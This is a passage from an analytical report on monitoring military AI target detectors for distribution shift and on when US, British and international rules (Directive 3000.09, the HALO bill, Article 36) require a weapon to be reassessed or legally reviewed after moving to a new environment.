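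Those figures probably overstate CALD's performance a little, because the researchers used data they knew had shifted to choose a setting for each dataset. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting. The method does not cover concept shift or deliberate attack, so a commander worried about decoys would need something else.

### Testing every week without constant false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate sounds strict, but an army that ran it every week over unchanged desert would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Conformal test martingales prevent this build-up by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that new cases will look different from old ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the stake tends not to grow. With M_t as the stake after *t* cases:

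P(M_t ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the army sets the alarm to go off when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to ignore mild shifts. When the inputs begin to change, the software reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the second does not, the likely cause is concept shift. On three datasets, the software detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a similar method that tracked errors directly. But the main monitor needs the true answer for every case, so it can detect decoys only if somebody keeps checking which tanks were real.

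The guarantee also assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, which is false for successive frames of drone video. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran such a monitor on real streams of data, including traffic and weather. With a 5% limit on false alarms, about 7 of their 135 runs should have raised an alarm if the assumption held and nothing had changed, but all 135 did. The streams may have contained some real changes, but the monitor also raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, when the forecasting model it watched was continually adjusting itself. On artificial scores that met the assumption, it raised an alarm in at most 1 run of 60. An army could easily check for this problem by running its monitor on long recordings from the approved environment and counting the alarms.

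### How many true answers does a check need?

Suppose the army knows that the detector was right on 95% of images in its approved environment and wants to find out if accuracy has fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of randomly chosen cases it needs is about:

n = [(1.645√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842√(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

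The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. In 150 cases a detector that is 95% accurate makes seven or eight mistakes on average, and one that is 90% accurate makes 15. Smaller falls take many more cases to detect, about 820 for a fall to 93% compared with about 45 for a fall to 85%.

Checking 150 cases may be practical for measuring overall accuracy. But if the army wants to know whether the detector still finds 95% of armoured vehicles, it needs 150 images that each contain one. If vehicles appear in one image out of 500, it would have to search about 75,000 images to find that many.

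In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the labelling work by having a second model predict the answers for most cases. A person supplies the true answers for a few, and the software uses those to correct for the second model's mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images, with one true answer and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the true answers raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no true answers never raised one.

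The saving was therefore about 40 true answers out of 800, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far looser than 5%. Their monitor also averages the error rate over the whole period since it started, so a recent rise in errors may barely change the average after a long good record. If the drone's error rate were 5% for 40 weeks and then jumped to 15%, the average would take another 40 weeks to reach 10%. The army would have to restart the average whenever the drone moved.

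### Missing and one-sided reports after a strike

An analyst can label a clear image in seconds, but may make the same mistake as the detector when the image shows a blurred shape under branches. To confirm what the object is, the army needs a better view from another sensor or a person on the ground. This is harder after a strike, because the explosion may leave little to identify, an attack drone destroys its own camera, and the site is often in territory that the army cannot enter. The enemy may also tow away the wreck, or leave a burnt-out decoy in place to encourage more strikes on decoys.

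Missing reports only slow the check down if they go missing at random. They bias it if a correct strike is more or less likely than a mistaken one to produce a usable report. Let *a* be the true share of strikes that hit a real armoured vehicle, *r₁* the chance of a report after a correct strike and *r₀* the chance after a mistaken one. The share of reports that describe a correct strike is:

a·r₁ / (a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀)

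Suppose the army makes 200 strikes on the strength of the detector's alarms, and 180 of them (90%) hit armoured vehicles.

| Pattern of reporting | Reports of correct strikes | Reports of mistaken strikes | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all strikes | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 70% of correct strikes, 20% of mistaken ones | 126 | 4 | 97% |
| 30% of correct strikes, 90% of mistaken ones | 54 | 18 | 75% |

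The second pattern could occur if a burning tank is easy to recognise from the air while a flattened barn is recorded as "inconclusive". The third could occur if residents report dead civilians but no one confirms routine successes. More reports of the same kind would make either wrong figure look more certain.

Delay can have the same effect. If the crew confirms a destroyed tank from its own video within an hour but an inquiry into a mistaken strike takes six months, the newest reports will always look too good. They may also describe an environment that has since changed.

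Strike reports may show what the army hit, but they also leave out everything it did not strike, including tanks that the drone flew past, so the army cannot use them to estimate the share of vehicles found. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the same problem in lending and bail, where a decision-maker learns the outcome only for people it accepted or released. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that systematically hidden answers can look like a concept shift, which is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A new reporting rule at headquarters could therefore be mistaken for a concept shift in the field.

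The best protection is to pick the cases at random before anyone knows how they turned out, include images that raised no alarm, and follow up every one. Some cases will still be unresolved. If analysts settle 120 of 150 cases and the detector was right in 114 of them, its accuracy on those cases is 95%. Its accuracy on all 150 could be anywhere from 76% (if it was wrong in every unresolved case) to 96% (if it was right in all of them). A commander should see that range as well as the 95%.

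### What crews notice

A crew may notice a concept shift that leaves the images statistically unchanged. For example, they may realize that a "tank" that has sat in the same field for a week without leaving tracks is probably a decoy. Crews also hear about things the camera doesn't record, such as that the harvest has started or that families are fleeing along a road the enemy used last month. They also know when the mission changes, which no test on the images can detect.

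Crews can also miss a change of environment. They see the detector's alarms but rarely its misses, and they are less inclined to check a system that is usually right. The Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their software. In 1991, Israeli data recorders revealed the drift in the Patriot's range gate. An army needs both crew reports and recorded data, and it can treat each report as a reason to label a fresh random sample, even when the crew cannot prove its suspicion.

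### Responding to an alarm

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent methods for detecting harmful shift because none of them connects an alarm to a procedure for responding. After an alarm, the army could stop using the detector, hand its task to the crew or narrow its use. On the drone, for example, the detector might still pick out images for an analyst to look at first but no longer propose targets.

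The choice depends partly on how often alarms are false. Suppose a harmful change begins in one week out of 50, and a weekly test detects 80% of such changes with a 5% false-alarm rate. Then the chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

The army would get two or three false alarms a year. If each one grounded the drone for two weeks, patrols would lose its warnings for about five weeks a year, and soldiers could die as a result. Crews who saw that three alarms in four were false might also start to ignore them. It makes more sense to start with a less disruptive response, in which the army stops the detector from proposing targets, has the crew watch the raw video, and labels enough random images to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

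A weapon that picks its own target leaves no time for reassessment during an attack. If its software flags the scene as unfamiliar seconds before impact, the weapon should normally abort, because nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Handing over to an operator works only if the radio link holds and the operator has time to understand the scene. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon does under jamming, including where it can safely come down.

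Retraining a model automatically after an alarm is risky. In Han and Qu's experiments, each alarm made the forecasting model adjust itself more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the error to about 12 times that of the same model without the monitor. An enemy could also exploit any automatic response, for example by lighting smoky fires to make drones withdraw before an attack. The army can make this harder by keeping secret the cut-offs that trigger a response and having other sensors ready to take over.

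There must also be a rule for when to switch the detector back on. An alarm can stop because the environment has returned to normal, or because someone has added the new images to the reference data, so the software no longer flags them. Only the first justifies switching the detector back on without checking it against true answers from the new environment.

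## When do military testing rules demand a fresh assessment?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for a fresh assessment of an autonomous weapon in two main situations. A modified version that differs substantially from the approved one needs new approval from senior officials. A change in the operating environment can also require more testing, even if the weapon itself has not changed.

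### Which version is in force

The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the current text took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due on 3 September. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

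The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have written one without releasing it, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

Memorandum 11 gives only a rough idea of what an update might change. It tells the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that its AI is reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which is close to Parker's idea of adequacy in a context of use. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A directive based on that definition could require testers to try weapons well outside their intended environment, which would leave fewer surprises if the weapons were later used somewhere new. It could also let a developer argue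 that a robust weapon needs no new review when its environment changes.

### Which systems the senior review covers

The directive does not apply to the reconnaissance drone because it excludes unarmed platforms. Yet if the drone's crew passes a false alarm to a gun battery, the result may be as deadly as a mistake by an armed drone. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The definitions determine which systems the directive's triggers can cover.

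Suppose instead that the army arms the drone. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone sent to destroy a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in the valley is autonomous, because "any tank of this model" is not a specific group.

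An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three senior officials have to agree each time: the department's head of policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the head of either research or acquisition. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets
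- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The second exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode with its crew supervising. Yet the mistaken shots of 2003 happened because such a system was poorly matched to its surroundings, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The exemption removes one check on that kind of mismatch, though the directive's testing rules still apply to all four groups.

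A new environment can also blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The semi-autonomous category includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided that crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will see only the targets they selected. Suppose the seeker searches one square kilometre, and other vehicles that it might mistake for a tank are scattered at random with an average density of *d* per square kilometre. The chance that none of them is in view is:

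P(no other vehicle) = e^(−d)

The chance is 99% in a desert with one such vehicle per 100 square kilometres, but about 14% over farmland with two per square kilometre. The missile, its software and its crew's tactics are the same, but over the farmland the crew no longer controls what the missile hits. Someone could argue that the missile has become autonomous in practice and needs a senior review. The army could answer that its crews still maximise the probability, since 14% may be the best anyone can do there, and that the definition sets no minimum.

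### How different is "substantially" different?

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if any one of five things "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that planners expect from the enemy.

Only the first of the five describes the weapon's own software. The rest describe its use and surroundings, so under the rule a weapon may no longer be covered by its approval even if most of its parts stay the same.

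The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not "substantially". The rule narrows the term somewhat by requiring that the differences put the modified weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. So the answer depends on how the three officials worded their approval. An approval of the armed drone for "daylight strikes on armoured vehicles in open desert" would clearly exclude a version for woodland. An approval for "strikes on armoured vehicles in land operations" would arguably include that version, even if no one had tested it over woodland. A developer who expects to sell the drone widely has good reason to ask for the broader wording.

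Outsiders cannot check which wording is more common. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

The first judgement also falls to an interested party, because the military service that owns a weapon decides whether to submit it for review. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when the service or agency asks. A service facing months of extra work could decide in good faith that woodland is only slightly different from scrub.

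The wording offers some protection against a series of small changes. Reviewers must compare a modified version with the weapon they previously approved, so the desert drone remains the baseline until officials review the evidence again.

### Sending the same weapon somewhere new

Suppose the three officials approved the armed drone to find and attack tanks by itself in open desert, and a commander now wants to use it in the woods with the same software. It is hard to tell whether the drone needs a new senior review.

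The directive's text gives two reasons to think that the rule doesn't apply to the drone. First, the rule covers "modified versions", and a related passage covers a "variant" of an approved weapon. Second, the directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review starts when someone proposes the weapon for formal development or fielding. The glossary defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use, and the drone has already been in use for a year.

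However, the directive waives a new review only if a previous approval covers the weapon. An approval for open desert does not obviously cover the same drone over woodland. It would also be odd if a change of environment could not trigger a review alone but could when combined with a change of battery, since the battery has nothing to do with the risk.

A separate rule for combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a type of warfare, supports both readings of the rule on substantial differences. Commanders must make sure that weapons are not "employed or modified" in ways that fall outside the four exemptions without specific approval. The drafters covered unmodified weapons here by adding the word "employed", and they could have done the same in the rule on substantial differences but did not. But the passage also shows that they knew a change of use could matter as much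 as a change of design.

Whether or not a weapon has been modified, combatant commanders must also use it in a manner consistent with its "design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine", tactics and approval. A workable reading of this duty would let a commander use the drone where its test results give real grounds for confidence. A stricter reading would limit the drone to the conditions testers tried, which is impractical when the possible combinations run into the billions. A looser one would permit any use that the test results do not contradict, so a drone tested only in the desert could be used in woods. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, support the middle reading. They call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life.

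Whether the drone needs a new senior review therefore depends mostly on its approval. If the approval limits the drone to desert, the commander cannot send it to the woods unless the senior officials extend the approval. If the approval does not mention terrain, the rules probably require no new senior review, only monitoring and perhaps more testing.

| What the army sends to the woods | New senior review? | Monitoring and retesting under the directive? |
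|---|---|---|
| The unarmed drone | No, the directive excludes it | No, though other testing rules apply |
| An armed drone whose operator selects each target | No, it is exempt | Yes |
| An unmodified drone that selects its own targets | Depends on the wording of its approval | Yes |
| The same drone with its detector retrained on woodland | Yes, if the version falls outside the approval | Yes, including tests of the new software |
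| The operator-controlled drone with a new autonomous mode | Yes, unless a defensive or non-lethal exemption applies | Yes |

### Watching for changes after approval

The monitoring duty applies whether or not a weapon has been modified. The service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring to identify when changes in its design or operating environment require more testing. The service works with the department's research chief and the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office. The duty also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to most of the versions in the table.

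This is the directive's clearest recognition that a weapon can become unfit without changing. However, the monitoring is meant only to preserve "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised people. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The duty therefore applies if the drone starts attacking tractors in the woods, but it may not apply if the drone flies past half the tanks, because it has hit nothing by mistake, even though a patrol relying on it could drive into an ambush.

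The senior officials must make a broader check before an autonomous weapon can be fielded. They must verify that a monitoring regime is in place for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. Under the glossary, any loss of intended function is a failure, and the causes include decoys, jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations. That definition would cover the missed tanks. But weapons exempt from the senior review are also exempt from this check.

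The directive does not give an accuracy below which the army must retest, a deadline for retesting, or a rule on whether crews may keep using the weapon in the meantime. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 150 randomly chosen cases, as calculated for the drone, and detecting a smaller fall takes far more. A service could satisfy the directive's wording with a monitor that would miss most five-point falls.

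Some Pentagon teams may not have planned to monitor their AI after deployment. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the congressional watchdog GAO, reviewed the department's guidance on responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the AI in an operational environment. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so ten projects are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

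### Tests for new operating states

A further trigger depends on the weapon's internal status. The directive defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A "state transition matrix" describes which states the system can move between. For the armed drone, the matrix might be:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
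| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | No |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change to it must be tested to make sure that critical safety features still work. These tests must identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state is then tested as the independent testing office directs, and a change to the matrix of transitions between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

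Suppose the contractor adds a fifth state, in which the drone circles and waits if it loses its radio link. This raises the number of possible moves between states from 12 to 20, so testers have eight more to check. The most dangerous would be a move from waiting to attacking, because nobody could call off the attack. The rule is good at catching this kind of change, which an engineer might otherwise present as a small software fix.

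The operating-state rule would not require a fresh assessment when the drone moves from desert to woods. The drone still searches, tracks, attacks and returns, so the list of states and the matrix stay the same, even if the detector makes ten times as many mistakes while searching. Jamming could also keep the drone in its waiting state for hours, when the desert tests put it there for a few minutes. The rule would not apply then either, because the waiting state isn't new, though testers know very little about how the drone behaves in it. The rule covers changes inside the weapon, so the army has to rely on monitoring to detect changes outside it.

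### Quick reprogramming and urgent waivers

The directive also requires tests of AI-enabled weapons to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Before a weapon is fielded, testers must show that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. This requirement is sensible for a weapon that will meet new conditions. In the California aircraft experiment, the detector's accuracy was five percentage points short of its goal, and about 150 local images recovered two of those points.

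But the old test results may no longer hold for the retrained detector. "Algorithms" is one of the five grounds for a new senior review, so a large enough change to them brings the drone back to the three officials. A careful commander who has the drone retrained for woodland may therefore face more review than a careless one who sends it unchanged. The monitoring duty should correct this by requiring tests of the unchanged drone too, but it has less force because nobody senior has to sign anything before the drone flies.

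Any of the officials who conduct the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it for "urgent military need". The waiver covers the approvals and related checks, including the check that a monitoring regime exists. It does not cover the separate duties to test, to monitor and to use a weapon consistently with its testing. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require a review after the emergency has passed.

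Urgent needs tend to arise in new environments. Engineers modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War because crews were facing a missile they had never fought. A waiver in such a case may save lives, but it removes the senior officials' check when the old evidence is weakest. LawAI lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026.

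The 2012 directive let the deputy secretary waive the senior review but expressly kept the legal review requirement. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. The 2012 version already required tests of new operating states. It had no exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and it came before the department's AI principles of 2020. The basic definition hardly changed, although the 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to a "human operator" and the current text only to an "operator". According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department said when it announced the 2023 version that the core of the directive was unchanged.

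### A smaller office to direct the tests

Several of the directive's triggers depend on the director of operational test and evaluation. The director sets standards for testing changes to a weapon, directs the tests of new operating states and helps to arrange monitoring. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The August 2026 cuts were in addition to this reduction.

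The cuts left all of the director's duties in place, and the services have their own testers, who may know a weapon better. But those testers belong to the same organisations that want to field it. Where the directive calls for tests "as directed by" the independent office, that office may never order them if it has too few people to examine a software change.

### The case for speed

Memorandum 11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption while competitors fielded their own systems. It also argues that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, delaying it means more harm to civilians as well as a military disadvantage. Hegseth went further in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

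His orders on counter-drone weapons apply this view. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo that directs reviewers to treat delays as operational risks. The memo also sets up a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, which could spare each base from repeating the same work. A revised memo in November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). That rule does not require a similar record when a reviewer approves a system too soon.

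The argument for speed is strongest when a retest takes a long time. Suppose the armed drone saves one soldier a month, and there is a one in ten chance that it would kill ten civilians in the woods before anyone noticed a problem. If a two-week test would reveal that problem, waiting for it would lead to half a soldier's death on average and prevent one civilian death. If the test takes three months, three soldiers would die on average to prevent that one death. These numbers are invented and leave out the legal duty to protect civilians, but they show why an army that wants to retest reliably also has to learn to retest quickly, and they don't support skipping a test that takes a few days.

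The Pentagon will soon have more decisions to make about when to reassess its drones. It plans to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could move drones between regions more easily than separate services do now, and could keep one record of where each drone has worked.

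### Objections and proposals in Congress

A week after Memorandum 11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the planned update, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of American or allied troops and of civilians in countries that host US forces (Gallego, 2026). The United States might lose its bases or its right to fly over a country after such an incident. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

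Gallego asked six questions, including how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and requested answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the week after sending the letter. He was objecting to a text that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, but it gives little indication of how the Pentagon should choose when speed and testing conflict.

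Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers who depend on a weapon do have reason to want it reliable, but that incentive is weaker for mistaken strikes than for missed tanks, because crews may never learn that a strike was mistaken. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human input.

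Congress could limit what an update may remove by putting parts of the directive into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one such proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), known as the HALO bill, on 8 June. Its monitoring clause closely follows the directive's but makes three changes:

| | Directive 3000.09 | HALO bill |
|---|---|---|
| What a change may require | More testing | More testing or legal review |
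| What the weapon must continue to do | Avoid unintended engagements and resist interference | The same, and also function as intended and comply with the law |
| How monitoring works | The owning service provides for it | The defence secretary maintains procedures for continuous monitoring "to the greatest extent possible" |

The phrase "function as intended" would close the gap over missed tanks, because a drone that finds only half the vehicles it should does not meet that standard. The bill also requires designers to build in a stop so that a weapon, even an unmodified one, cannot materially expand its targets or geographic scope until a designated commander has reviewed the case. But "materially" is no clearer than "substantially", and a commander who needs the drone that night would judge less independently than three officials in Washington. Another clause would bar an uncrewed weapon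 that loses its communications from selecting and engaging targets that no operator had chosen, which would settle in law what the drone does under jamming.

The Senate's draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027 takes a similar approach. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it would write the department's review process for autonomous weapons into law, along with testing requirements and a central store of incident reports. The incident reports might help most with new environments, because an officer planning to move a weapon currently has no simple way to find out what happened when another unit moved a similar one.

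### How British rules treat a new context

British policy places less weight on whether anyone has modified the system. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* sets five ethical principles for military AI. The reliability principle requires the ministry to regularly review and test the limits within which a system performs acceptably, particularly when the system learns over time or when forces deploy it in new contexts. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, directs defence organisations on how to apply these principles. It covers AI throughout defence, so the British Army would have to consider a fresh assessment even for the unarmed drone with unchanged software.

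British practice also requires safety evidence for a particular setting. Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's standard for safety management, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". When the drone moves to the woods, its desert safety case may still be correct for the desert, but it doesn't establish that the drone is safe in the woods. The drone's owners would have to show that the old evidence also applies there or collect new evidence.

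On paper, the British rule handles the unmodified drone better than the American rule on "modified versions", but it is no more precise about what makes a context new. If the original safety case described the drone's environment as "land operations in daylight", a British commander could argue that it already included the woods.

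## When does a changed environment call for a new legal review of a weapon?

A state has to know whether it may lawfully use a weapon, as well as whether the weapon works well enough. The main rule that makes states check lawfulness in advance is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a review of every "new" weapon but doesn't settle whether a weapon that an army already owns becomes new when the army uses it somewhere else.

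### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state must keep the weapon out of service if every use would be unlawful, and reviewers must restrict it if only some uses would be.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) defines weapons as instruments for carrying out attacks. Means of warfare include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones, rather than the tactics of a particular unit. Under these definitions, Article 36 covers unarmed reconnaissance drones, which Directive 3000.09 excludes, if their pictures help someone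 choose targets. It would not cover a drone that only mapped the terrain.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. Buchan cites an estimate from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Others may do so in secret, but he concludes that many parties probably don't meet their obligation. The question of reviewing a weapon again hardly arises for states that show no sign of having reviewed it at all.

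The United States is not a party to the treaty, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and did so before the treaty existed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense (2017), Army lawyers advised during the First World War that armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. The US government denies that customary law, which binds states through their general practice, requires such reviews. Buchan disagrees in part, arguing that every state's duty to "ensure respect" for the law of war obliges it to check a weapon before fielding it, though this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36.

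### Does "new" describe the weapon or its use?

The best-known guidance comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, in Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). Its list of what counts as new appears in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. The list includes:

- a weapon that a state acquires for the first time, even if it is not technically new
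- a weapon that someone modifies after it has passed a review
- an existing weapon whose legality may be affected by a treaty the state has just joined.

A weapon can therefore count as "new" even if nobody has altered it, as in the first and last of these cases. If the army sold an unaltered drone to a neighbouring state, the neighbour would have to review it. Buchan gives a good reason: the buyer may want to combine the weapon with methods that the maker never considered. An army that takes its own drone from desert to woodland may also use it in a way the maker never considered, yet the ICRC's list doesn't mention a new operating environment.

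Other parts of the guidance come closer to addressing a changed environment. The guide states that reviewers cannot assess a weapon in isolation from how it is used, and an ICRC information sheet tells them to examine expected use as well as design. Some governments go further. In a 2016 statement quoted by Buchan, Britain's defence ministry said it would review a system again after any change in its "use or capability". Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons to their whole time in service.

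Buchan thinks that continuous review goes beyond what Article 36 requires. In his view, an existing weapon becomes new only through a "material change" to the weapon, means or method. For example, a program that defends a state's own computer networks needs another review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone does not need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. Sending the drone to the woods does not change the weapon, and it is hardly a new method if "method" means something as broad as high-altitude bombing. The practical case for this reading is strong, because armies move their weapons all the time. If new terrain always required a new review, lawyers would have to review even rifles again whenever soldiers took them into a forest.

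Work on cyber weapons offers an intermediate position. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano point out that programmers tailor cyber tools to particular targets and often have to modify them, even during hostilities, so repeated reviews may be necessary. They suggest borrowing a distinction from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an experts' guide to the law of cyber operations, under which "significant changes" require a new review but minor ones that don't alter operational effects do not. The comparison is limited, though, because a tool written for one network has a single environment that the reviewer can study, while a fleet of drones may work in a dozen.

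A better argument for reviewing the moved drone is that its first review may be incomplete, whether or not the drone counts as "new". Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. If everyone expected the drone to fly over desert, nobody has determined whether using it over farms and woodland would be lawful, and the state would still have to complete its first review. The main difficulty is timing, since Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, and the army adopted the drone a year ago.

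In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja favour looking at what a system does and which legal rules govern those functions over parsing the treaty. They warn that an overly legalistic approach can make reviews less useful. The drone's detector distinguishes armoured vehicles from everything else, and the woods affect that function. Under their approach, the move would call for a new review, but a state that does only what the treaty clearly demands can decline to follow it.

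### Why the setting matters more when software selects targets

Whether an attack is lawful has always depended on its surroundings. In an example from Buchan, a soldier who fires blindly into dense trees because she hears rustling is probably making an indiscriminate attack, meaning one not aimed at a specific military target. The attack probably isn't indiscriminate if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to ambush her from those trees. The rifle is the same in both cases, so a review of the rifle couldn't have settled whether the attack was lawful, and the soldier has to make that judgement herself.

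When software selects the target, part of the targeting judgement is built into the weapon before anyone knows where it will be used. Vestner and Rossi therefore conclude in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (an earlier article with the same title as the cyber comparison) that reviews of such systems must cover targeting law as well as the rules on weapons. Targeting law includes distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precautions to reduce civilian harm, all of which depend on who and what is nearby.

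Suppose the armed drone attacks 90% of the armoured vehicles it sees and, by mistake, one civilian vehicle in 200.

| | Desert | Wooded, populated region |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles seen | 50 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles seen | 10 | 2,000 |
| Correct attacks | 45 | 9 |
| Mistaken attacks (average) | 0.05 | 10 |
| Share of attacks that are mistaken | About 1 in 900 | More than half |

The error rates are the same in both columns. In the desert, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the drone distinguishes soldiers from civilians well. In the second region, it attacks civilians more often than soldiers, and the army would struggle to argue that it can direct the drone at military targets there. The ICRC (2026) notes in a position paper on autonomous weapons that the law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives. Neither the paper nor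 Article 36 gives a percentage that counts as reliable, so a reviewer has to choose one.

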